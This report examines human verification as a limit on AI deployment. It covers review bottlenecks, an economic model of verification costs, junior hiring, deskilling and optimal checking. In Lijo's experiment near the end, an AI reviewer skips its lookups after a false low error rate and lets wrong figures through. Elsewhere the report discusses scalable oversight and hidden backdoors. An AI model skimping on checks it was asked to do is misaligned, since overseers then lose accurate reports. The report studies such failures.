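# Human verification as a limit on AI deployment, and what regulation could require of human oversight

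## What it means for checking to limit the use of AI

AI systems now write software, draft legal briefs, propose diagnoses and run research experiments, often faster than people can read the results. Someone still has to check whether the results are right, and the people and tools able to do that are scarce. Some economists and engineers expect this scarcity to limit what society gets from AI more than any weakness of the models. But some organisations use the output without checking it. A rule that requires human review changes a great deal at these organisations, but little at those that already wait for review.

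### Verification, testing and responsibility

Verification means finding out whether a piece of work is correct and fit for its purpose after it has been generated, that is, produced by a person or a machine. For example, a model may generate a contract, which a lawyer then verifies by comparing the clauses with the client's instructions. A careful human writer does both at once, so there was little reason to measure checking separately when people wrote everything themselves. The cost to verify includes expert time and the wait until errors appear. Verification capacity is the amount of output that the available people and tools can check to a stated standard in a given time.

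Testing a model before release is different from checking its output. The developer runs the model on a sample of tasks to estimate how often it fails. Good results can justify checking less, but they do not show whether a particular output is correct, such as whether the brief on a lawyer's desk cites a case that exists. In AI governance, "verification" can also mean establishing the properties of a system that somebody else controls, as one country might wish to do with another's. This is a separate problem, which the FAR.AI talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* describes.

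Accepting responsibility for work is also not the same as verifying it, because a person can sign for work without having looked at it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approving AI-written output without understanding it "meaningless". *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame without having had real control.

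The law assigns responsibility partly by role. Under *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a company sells a diagnostic model to a hospital that runs it on patients, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Liability for harm can rest on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or it can be strict, meaning the defendant pays regardless of the care taken. How much a hospital checked is central to a negligence claim. It is in principle irrelevant under strict liability, though a firm that must pay for every error still has a reason to look for them.

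### A process with two stages

Economists call a limit a binding constraint if relaxing it a little would raise total output, while relaxing any other limit would change nothing. At a hypothetical software firm, programmers write 20 changes to the product each week. Five reviewers work 40 hours a week each, and a proper review takes 8 hours, so the firm can check 25 changes a week. It puts all 20 into use. The binding constraint is how many changes the programmers can write, so hiring a sixth reviewer would not increase the number put into use.

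AI tools then multiply the programmers' output by eight, to 160 changes a week. The firm puts 25 of them into use, because a two-stage process can run no faster than its slower stage, which is now review. The other 135 join the queue each week. Doubling production to 320 would not increase the number put into use, but each new reviewer would add five a week.

All of this holds only while the firm insists on spending eight hours reviewing each change. It could instead spread the same 200 hours over all 160 changes, at 75 minutes each, or review 25 in full and release the rest unread. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious fault, a full review catches 80% of these faults, a 75-minute review catches 30%, and repairs take no extra review time. Faults that pass review and reach the person who uses the work are called escaped defects.

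| Weekly figures | Changes in use | Faults caught | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, full review | 20 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| With AI, full review and a queue | 25 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| With AI, 75 minutes for each change | 160 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| With AI, 25 reviewed and 135 released unread | 160 | 2.0 | 14.0 |

The hurried reviewers catch three times as many faults as they did before AI, which might look like success in a quarterly report, but they also miss 28 times as many.

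Naito expresses the limit as an inequality. If V is the number of items that need review, L the reviewer time each one needs and C the reviewer time available, proper review is possible only while V × L ≤ C. Above that limit, some items go unread or each gets less attention. If each item contains an error with probability p and reviewers detect an error with probability d, the institution on average finds Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents' average validity was lower. Hiring reviewers helps for a while. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays the shortfall by 2.6 years.

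Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the steps that don't speed up limit how much faster a single piece of work can be finished. If checking takes a fifth of the total time and does not speed up, even instant production makes the whole job only five times faster.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Checking could limit how much AI output people use, how much they can use safely, or how much the output is worth, and it could limit any one of these without limiting the others. Murray touches on all three within a few paragraphs of *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, which describes an economic model by Catalini, Hui and Wu. He writes that code ships without being audited, that hidden risk builds up as a result, and that the benefits of AI are capped.

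The deployment claim is that checking limits how much AI output gets used at all. If this is true, finished work would pile up in front of reviewers, or institutions would turn it away. Adding reviewers would also increase use, while generating output faster would not. The preprint server arXiv has turned work away. Naito recounts that in 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review and position papers that had not passed peer review, and that in 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. If use kept climbing while the hours of review stayed flat, that would be evidence against the claim.

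Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company, which develops the Claude models. Yet in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Human review may well have slowed the company down, but it did not keep the volume of merged code anywhere near its 2024 level.

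The safety claim is that checking limits how much AI output people can use while keeping harm from escaped defects within an accepted level. Only defects found in use can test this claim, since reviewers who look less also find less. The claim gains support if harm rises when there is more output than reviewers can check, then falls when review time is restored. It loses support if review time per item shrinks and harm does not grow, because models make fewer errors or automatic tests catch what people used to catch. The assessment also depends on whether one measures the rate of escaped defects or their total. If volume grows eightfold, the share of items with an escaped defect must fall to an eighth to keep the number of defects constant. Naito argues that the number matters more than the rate where errors do severe harm, but someone comparing AI with the human work it replaces will care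 more about the rate.

According to the value claim, unchecked output is worth less, so a shortage of checking limits the benefit of AI even where it does not limit the volume of output. Evidence for this would be output growing much faster than results, or buyers paying more for work that someone takes responsibility for. The claim would be false if unchecked work earned as much as checked work. Anthropic's figures are suggestive at most. Code per engineer rose eightfold, while the median of 130 research staff polled in March 2026 estimated their own output at about four times what it would have been without AI, which the company thinks is somewhat high. But the code was measured in lines, so wordier code would produce the same gap even with perfect checking.

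By hurrying its reviews instead of keeping a queue, the invented firm gains 135 changes a week but lets through 10.7 more defects. This is profitable as long as an escaped defect costs the firm less than about 12.6 times what a change earns. If customers or bystanders bear most of the damage, hurrying can remain profitable for the firm even when the total damage far exceeds the gains. In that case, the deployment claim is false, the safety claim is true, and a legal duty to review would change behaviour most. Where firms hold back voluntarily, the same duty would mostly require what they already do.

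### Why some work is cheap to check

Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished one only requires confirming that each of nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. The rules are complete and undisputed, and the grid contains everything needed to apply them. The formal counterpart in computer science is the interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover. Under the definition in lecture slides from MIT, an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and a lying prover has only a small probability of getting a false one accepted. The verifier does not have to trust the prover or repeat its work, but the claim has to be exact.

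Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), points out that preparation can make checking easier. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, while with good test cases anyone can check a new version quickly. But somebody must write those tests, and they cover only what that person thought to state. Alperen Keles makes this objection in a blog post on verification, arguing that two people are unlikely to write the same tests for the same system and that human reviewers typically check more than the tests they run cover.

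For other tasks, checking is no easier than doing the work. In Wei's example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

Omissions are especially hard to catch in long reports. A reviewer can trace each sentence to its source, but that won't reveal a study the author failed to find. To notice the gap, the reviewer must already know the field or repeat the search, and checking then takes nearly as much work as producing the report. With a business strategy, even repeating the work may not show whether the plan is good. A reviewer can test the arithmetic and the assumptions, but the plan's merit becomes visible only in the outcome, which also depends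 on luck, and nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out.

### From control rooms to language models

The worry is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined chemical plants and flight decks where designers had automated what they could and left a person to monitor the computer and take over when it failed. But skills fade without use, and even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. More fundamentally, if the computer was there because it decided faster and weighed more factors than a person could, the operator had no way to check its decisions in real time and could judge only whether they looked acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators made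 the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Her operators were what people now call humans on the loop, who monitor a system and step in to handle exceptions. A human in the loop approves each output before it is used. The European Commission's page on ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI lists both as ways to secure oversight. People in either role are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Later researchers measured this bias in experiments.

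Machine learning researchers encountered the problem when training AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the name "scalable oversight" to cases where the designer can judge a system's behaviour, but doing so often is too expensive. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. It could settle each case by asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask every time. Later work also considered behaviour that is hard to judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the expense of frequent evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour as separate obstacles.

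In a small experiment, Bowman and colleagues also gave non-experts hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable AI assistant to consult. People using the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and unaided people by up to 36. This suggests that people can get good answers from a source they cannot fully trust, though the questions all had fixed answers and only four participants' results were counted per task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) modeled how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capabilities of the overseer and the system being overseen, using games such as finding a backdoor hidden in code.

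In 2025 two AI researchers used ease of checking to predict what AI would learn to do. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The tasks best suited to training have an agreed right answer and a fast, reliable check that can run on many attempts at once and rank them. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, wrote that older software automates what people can specify and AI automates what they can verify, because a model can practise any task on which its attempts can be scored automatically. He therefore expected creative and strategic work to lag. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy expects everything to become automatable eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

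Both predictions concern the automatic scoring of attempts during training. They don't cover whether anyone will check the work a trained model later delivers, which can include essays and strategies that no automatic process can score. If Wei and Karpathy are right, AI improves first where checking is easiest, so early experience will make the problem look milder than it later becomes. Yet Anthropic reports its bottleneck in software, one of Wei and Karpathy's prime examples of checkable work. A test suite can score a change in seconds, but a person may need hours to understand what the change does to a large product. For Bodkin and colleagues, the volume of output therefore already threatens to overwhelm human oversight, long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

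## The economic case that human checking is the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the paper behind Murray's article, gives the fullest economic version of the argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The paper compares the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. It argues that machine work is getting cheaper much faster than human checking, and that the difference will decide how much AI is worth.

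### Two costs and four zones

In the model, the cost of having AI do a task is:

cost to automate = task complexity ÷ (compute × knowledge)

Complexity stands for how many things one would have to measure to get the task right, so it is low for a spelling correction and high for a business strategy. Knowledge includes both public science and a firm's private data. The cost of checking the result is:

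cost to verify = expert wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether the work was good, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. A long delay raises the cost of checking, even if the work takes only minutes to read, because whoever approves it is answerable for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers that cost because an expert can often predict the outcome.

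A firm gives a task to AI if the cost to automate is below what a person would charge. The firm can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two tests sort all tasks into four zones. The invented examples below assume that each task takes a person one hour at a wage of $100, compute times knowledge equals 10, experience equals 10, the verification budget is $50, and a year has 2,000 working hours.

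| Task | Complexity | Feedback delay | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in well-tested software | 100 | 0.1 hours | $10 | $1 | Safe industrial |
| Write a hiring plan for next year | 200 | 2,000 hours | $20 | $20,000 | Runaway risk |
| Repair a leaking pipe | 5,000 | 4 hours | $500 | $40 | Human artisan |
| Settle a feud between business partners | 8,000 | 2,000 hours | $800 | $20,000 | Pure tacit |

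The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks that are cheap enough both to automate and to check, here one in four. The measurability gap is the share of tasks cheap enough to automate minus the share cheap enough to check. Both shares are one half in this example, so the gap is zero, even though the AI's hiring plan is too expensive to check. The pipe offsets the hiring plan because it is cheap enough to check but not to automate. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the size of the runaway risk zone is what matters.

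If compute grows tenfold, the costs to automate fall to $1, $2, $50 and $80, and AI can take over all four tasks. Pipe repair enters the safe zone, which doubles the verifiable share to one half. But the feud joins the hiring plan in the risk zone, so the gap also rises to one half. More compute can't raise the verifiable share further, because both remaining tasks are too expensive to check. If experience then halves, checking the pipe repair costs $80, and the verifiable share drops back to a quarter. The paper forecasts that compute will keep increasing the number of tasks AI can do, while the loss of experience makes more of them too expensive for people to check.

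### Why the shortage does not stop deployment

A firm that cannot afford to check the AI's hiring plan may use it anyway, because it saves $80 compared with a person's plan. Suppose one AI plan in a hundred does $50,000 more damage than a person's plan would have done, an average of $500 per plan. If the firm bears a tenth of that damage and employees and creditors bear the rest, the firm gains $30 per plan and they lose $450. Catalini and colleagues say that the bottleneck "does not stop deployment" but makes unverified deployment privately rational. They expect liability rules to change this calculation and rivalry between countries to make it worse. Of the three claims distinguished earlier, the paper therefore supports the safety claim and the value claim, and it contradicts the deployment claim.

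The model also includes a cost to society, which the authors call the "Trojan Horse" externality:

leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far AI agents pursue what people want. The verifiable share here is the share of deployed work that can be verified. With 100 units of agent labour, alignment of 0.9 and half the work verifiable, the leak is 5 units, which are subtracted from what the economy can consume or invest. The leak is meant to capture work that looks like real output, such as code that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability. The paper warns of a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output booms while people get less of what they need.

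### What the conclusion owes to its assumptions

The model's production equation defines output as human hours on routine tasks plus the verifiable share of agent labour, so unverified work adds nothing. Perfect alignment would reduce the leak to zero, but a correct program that nobody had reviewed would still add nothing to output. Part of the conclusion therefore follows from how the equation defines output.

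The assumption that unchecked work is worth nothing matters a great deal. Under it, if a quarter of 100 units of agent labour can be checked, the economy gets 25 units, and checking everything would add 75. If unchecked work were worth 80% as much as checked work, the economy would already get 85, and checking everything would add only 15. The true percentage surely differs between a film recommendation and a drug dose. In the paper's account, firms deploy unverified agents because the output earns them money in the short run, but the production equation has no term for this.

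The equations also support a weaker claim than the prose. The abstract says the binding constraint on growth is "human verification bandwidth", but in the equations verified work is a fixed share of agent labour, so it grows with compute even if nobody spends another hour checking. The formula for the cost to verify also omits the length of the work and the number of tasks waiting. Unlike Naito's inequality, these equations therefore cannot represent a queue, although the paper's text does say that the verified share falls once deployment exceeds what checkers have time to verify.

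The paper combines human judgement with measurable work in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which more of either input always raises output. If the two inputs have equal weight and agents do nearly all the measurable work, quadrupling agent labour doubles the inputs' combined contribution without any more judgement. At the software firm in the earlier example, by contrast, additional code was useless until someone reviewed it. The paper cites work by Jones and Tonetti in which the weakest step holds back everything else, but uses Cobb-Douglas because it is easier to handle. In this model, adding agents eventually becomes harmful because the leak grows in proportion to agent labour while output grows more slowly. Better alignment postpones that point and perfect alignment removes it, so scarce checking is a problem here to the extent that agents can't be trusted.

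The case against letting AI check AI rests on a number the authors stipulate. They accept that AI checking will become almost free as compute grows. But they multiply the rate at which alignment decays by a penalty "much greater than 1", on the grounds that similar models share blind spots and will make correlated errors, mistakes that the producer and the checker have in common. Alignment settles at:

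oversight time ÷ (oversight time + drift sensitivity × measurability gap)

With oversight time and drift sensitivity both at 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, alignment settles at 0.67. Multiplying drift sensitivity by a penalty of 10 lowers alignment to 0.17, while a penalty of 1.5 lowers it only to 0.57. The gap in this formula must be the one that human checkers alone would leave, because if AI had closed the gap, the penalty would multiply zero and have no effect. The authors recommend independent, adversarial models as checkers, which suggests that the penalty depends on how the AI checking is designed. Tests of AI reviewers can give better evidence of the penalty's size than the formula can.

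This argument is theoretical. The authors take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of compute as given, and they illustrate the dynamics with numbers they chose. They do point out that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. This fits their account, but the code example also fits Wei's and Karpathy's view that AI improves fastest where a machine can score its attempts.

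### Where the next generation of checkers comes from

The forecast of a shrinking supply of checkers depends on two mechanisms. In the "Missing Junior Loop", people become experts largely by doing routine work, and AI takes that work away. In its simplest form, the model has experience growing with the time spent on routine work and simulated practice, and fading at a constant rate. The stock settles where the two balance:

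long-run experience = (routine work + simulated practice) ÷ rate of fading

If people spend half their time on work that trains them and 5% of experience fades each year, experience settles at 10, as in the table above. If AI halves the training work, experience falls toward 5, where nobody could afford to check the pipe repair. Half the decline takes about 14 years, and the pipe repair becomes too expensive to check after about 10, so junior jobs could vanish long before anyone noticed a shortage of experts. The authors hope that simulated practice, partly with public funding, can make up for the lost training, but they add that AI can also learn any task that can be simulated perfectly.

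This result holds the expert's wage fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, wages rise faster than experience, so a more experienced expert costs more per check. If wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, halving experience makes each check 29% cheaper, so the loop would enlarge the verifiable share. A cheap checker who misses more errors is poor value, but the formula for verification cost has no term for missed errors.

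Catalini and colleagues call their other mechanism the "Codifier's Curse". When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by AI, the corrections record what the lawyer knows. A developer can train the next model on them, so the better experts do their job, the sooner AI can do it too. Lawyers as a group might gain by withholding their corrections, but each expects a competitor to sell if they don't. The paper treats this as an extension to its core model. In its advice to companies, it also describes a benefit of such records, which is that a library of past failures and resolved disputes helps people judge new cases faster. The same records can make both automation and checking cheaper, and the paper does not establish which effect is larger.

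### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The Missing Junior Loop occurs only if firms hire fewer beginners, fewer people then become experts, and human checking becomes scarcer as a result. Employment data can test only the first of these steps.

The best-known figures come from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its records of millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which compiles these and other indicators, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 11% in the most exposed occupations since November 2022 and grown by 10% in the least exposed.

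Whether AI caused the divergence is disputed. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) blame interest rates, overhiring at technology companies and remote work. The remote work explanation is the most developed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a study by Lambert and Schindler of job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries. The study found that remote work explained the decline in entry-level employment better than AI did. Juniors are harder to train from a distance, and the decline began slightly before generative AI. However, jobs suited to remote work are mostly also exposed to AI (the correlation was 0.7), so it is hard to separate the two. In their November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a gap of 16% that persisted when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely, but they describe their results as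 early indicators, not causal estimates.

Two studies of narrower groups make pure coincidence less likely. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's coding agent, junior job postings grew less at firms more exposed to such agents, while senior postings showed no significant change. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compared technical roles and found no general shift away from juniors, but the change in junior hiring was about 16% worse in the four roles that involve the most coding than in the four that involve less. Interest rates alone would not obviously affect juniors in those roles in particular.

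However, *Will AI Replace Juniors* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites research on 110 economies in which job postings for occupations exposed to AI declined, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. It also cites German data in which the link between AI exposure and young people's employment was statistically insignificant once researchers controlled for remote work and the recession. AI probably explains some of the decline in junior hiring, especially in programming, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

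If expert checkers were already the scarce input, firms should also be keen to hire experienced people. US firms seem to be. Indeed figures in *The Capability Transfer* show that senior postings rose 14.7% in the year to May 2026, while entry-level postings fell 7.5%. In Germany, Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 firms in mid-2026. They had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff, who could oversee it. Managers instead expected AI to reduce that hiring over the following two years, though by less than their hiring of beginners.

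In an experiment within the survey, some managers imagined needing more capacity for standardised tasks, and others for tasks that call for judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, but rated human oversight only 0.15 points more important. So managers were more inclined to keep beginners on complex work, which might train them to check AI later. These are stated intentions, though, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may act differently.

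### Do people lose the skill to check?

Even if firms keep hiring, people who work with AI might lose the ability to work without it. The most cited evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after it.

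A fall of 6 percentage points in three months would be alarming, but the study had no control group. The review notes that a change in the patients, the season or some wider trend could also explain the fall.

A newer trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures, with no significant difference between the phases. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate was 36.3% after AI was removed, but once adjusted for differences between the patients, this was no better or worse than at the start.

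The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a moderate decline in detection, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. The odds ratio for detection after exposure to AI, compared with before, was 0.69 in Poland (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians (0.76 to 1.12). The evidence on the less experienced group is thin, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures after losing the AI.

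Neither study tests the Missing Junior Loop, which concerns people who never get to do the work. All of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies. Beane's research on robotic surgery, which Catalini and colleagues cite, is more relevant. It found that trainees had to pick up essential skills through unofficial "shadow learning". That they managed to learn at all suggests that people can acquire skills in other ways, though perhaps not everyone can. There is still no direct evidence that AI has reduced the number of people able to check it, but given the delays calculated above, we would not expect any yet even if the theory were correct.

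### Other candidates for the binding constraint

Compute is the obvious rival to human checking as the scarce input. Pascual Restrepo published a growth model in October 2025 in which AI eventually automates every task essential for growth. As Catalini and colleagues summarise it, output then expands with computing power, and wages approach the cost of the compute needed to replicate a person's skill. Workers as a whole earn at least as much as before, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

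The main question is whether AI can take over checking. Restrepo's result holds only if it can, or if checking isn't essential. Catalini and colleagues answer that unverified agents would drain the economy, but their argument depends partly on their definitions. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test suite, they count that check as execution rather than human verification. Human checking is then by definition whatever machines cannot yet check. Some of it will remain for some time, but the definition doesn't establish whether there will be enough to hold back growth.

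The scarce input may be knowing what to ask for. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a series of decisions, some of which are novel, meaning the AI cannot guess what the person wants. Someone must specify those decisions, and perfect checking would not help, because rejecting a wrong answer does not tell the AI what the right one is. In one simulation where 30% of decisions are novel, people spend about 84 units of effort per 100 decisions: 30 on specifying, 5 on checking and 49 on correcting errors. With a more capable agent that also corrects most of its own mistakes, the total drops to about 36 units, of which specifying still takes 30.

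These proportions depend on the cost parameters Liang chose, and a higher cost of checking would change them. He also admits that the model assumes its main result, that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. This could fail if AI learned a person's preferences during a task. The distinction between steering and verifying is still useful, because Catalini and colleagues put both into a single category of human time. Evidence that this time is scarce would not show whether people lack time to check the work or time to work out what they want. Reviewers can relieve a shortage of checking time but can do little to help people work out what they want.

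A third view is that organisations change slowly. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI will unfold over decades, because companies and institutions must reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology. Catalini and colleagues cite related research on the "Productivity J-Curve", in which productivity rises slowly because firms must first build procedures, skills and software around a technology.

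Meanwhile, individual use has spread quickly. In Rost and Stephany's German survey, 67% of respondents, most of them probably chief executives or board members, used AI daily or several times a week. The researcher Ethan Mollick has documented that some employees hide their use from managers. Both facts are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since an executive can consult a chatbot every day at a company whose procedures haven't changed in years. But hidden use means an organisation can depend on unchecked AI output well before it officially adopts the technology.

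Slow adoption and scarce checking also overlap. A hospital that delays using a diagnostic system because it can't check whether the system is reliable is counted in the statistics as a slow adopter. One could separate the two causes by making checks easier and seeing whether adoption speeds up. The result will vary between organisations. Easier checks would probably help Anthropic, which has a review bottleneck, but a company that hasn't yet connected AI to its own records would gain little from them.

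## How much checking of a single piece of AI work pays for itself

In the earlier example, the software firm's reviewers spent a fixed eight hours on each change. A real organisation can choose how long its reviewers spend, and each additional minute catches fewer errors than the one before. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when further checking stops being worth the time. The answer determines how many reviewers an organisation needs and how many errors still reach users.

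### The last minute worth spending

Suppose AI drafts a one-page brief with figures from company filings, and a reviewer compares it with the filings. If the draft contains an error, the reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−V/k)

If k is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. The formula comes from search theory, which analysts for the US Navy developed in the 1940s. The formula describes someone who searches steadily without knowing where the target is.

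Fixing a detected error takes R minutes, while an error that escapes costs somebody c minutes later. In Lijo's example R is 10 and c is 600, so each catch saves 590 minutes. A minute of checking therefore pays for itself if it has at least a 1 in 590 chance of finding an error. The first minute has the best chance, and if even that one isn't worthwhile, the reviewer should not check at all. This gives a threshold for the AI's error rate:

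threshold = k ÷ (c − R) = 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%

Above the threshold, the best checking time depends on the natural logarithm of the error rate:

checking time = k × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

Now imagine a company that produces 10,000 such drafts a day and whose reviewers each check for six hours.

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Reviewers needed | Errors caught per day | Errors escaping per day |
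|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 495 | 2,915 | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 343 | 915 | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 23 | 15 | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Repairs would occupy about 25 more people at an error rate of 10%, and less than one at 1%.

The number of escaping errors is the same in the first three rows because the reviewer always stops when the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error has dropped to 0.85%. Beyond that, another minute of checking costs more than it saves. A draft from a worse AI takes longer to reach this point. Better AI therefore speeds up checked work, but users don't see fewer errors until the AI's error rate falls below this threshold and checking stops.

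So better AI relaxes the limit on deployment. With the 1% system, the 343 reviewers could handle about 149,000 drafts a day. But if the company used all that capacity, about 1,260 errors would go undetected each day instead of 85, even though no single draft would be riskier than before.

The table also assumes that the company can hire as many reviewers as it wants and that it counts the full cost of escaped errors, including any part that falls on others. If the company had only 100 reviewers for the 10% system, each draft would get 3.6 minutes of checking and 487 errors would escape each day. One more minute of checking would then save almost six minutes of later work.

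Making checking easier, for example by linking each figure to its source, reduces the number of errors that escape but can increase the number of reviewers needed. If k falls from 5 to 2.5, the threshold and the number of escaping errors both halve. The 10% system then needs 220 reviewers instead of 343, but the 1% system needs 60 instead of 23, because checking that used to be too slow is now worthwhile.

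### What happens when reviewers trust the AI too much

These calculations require knowing the error rate. If the company believes that its system makes errors in 1% of drafts when the true rate is 10%, it employs 23 reviewers instead of 343. Checking and repairs then take about 12 minutes less per draft, which looks like a productivity gain in the company's time records. But 847 errors go uncaught each day instead of 85. The extra errors add 46 minutes per draft later, so the company loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall by underestimating the error rate.

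When reviewers underestimate the error rate by a factor of m but still check a little, the loss per draft is:

loss = k × (m − 1 − ln m)

Overestimating it tenfold would cost only 7 minutes per draft. When in doubt, it is cheaper to be too suspicious.

Lijo tested how over-trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked briefs containing nine figures, some with one error that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking every line saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

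In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through in 40 reviews. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about 7 fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the prompt, the reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage.

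Checking nothing would be sensible at the prices in the prompt if the 3% figure were true, so the result shows that false information can lead a reviewer to skip checking even when it follows its instructions. The AI reviewer's behavior is harder to justify under a third version of the prompt, which warned it to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

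The experiment supports the prediction about over-trust better than the rest of the theory. When Lijo varied the error rate and stated it truthfully, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of cases, whereas the formula calls for gradual adjustment. Nine lookups also caught every seeded error, so the experiment did not show a constant share of errors escaping review. The reviewer was a single AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people, whose reviewing other researchers have tested.

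### How to show that nobody needs to check

A company can stop checking once the error rate is below the threshold, but to establish that, it has to fully check many randomly chosen drafts, which is called a sampling audit. If the true error rate were at the threshold of 0.85%, the chance of finding no errors in 352 drafts would be only 5%. After 352 drafts without an error, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. The number of error-free drafts needed is about 3 divided by the threshold. If an escaped error lost the company 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would be lower, and the company would need almost 3,600 error-free drafts.

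An AI accurate enough to use unchecked will often fail this test. One that makes errors in 0.5% of drafts, for example, has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. The audits must also cover the kind of task the AI will later do unchecked. The figure of 352 assumes that audits find every error. If they miss a tenth of errors, the company needs about 390 clean results.

Lijo's own experiment included a case where review was unnecessary. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without an error. At the prompt's break-even error rate of 4.5%, about 67 clean briefs would have justified skipping review. However, the 140 briefs covered only 20 sets of filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 independent audits. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, took 3.2 times as long and prevented no errors.

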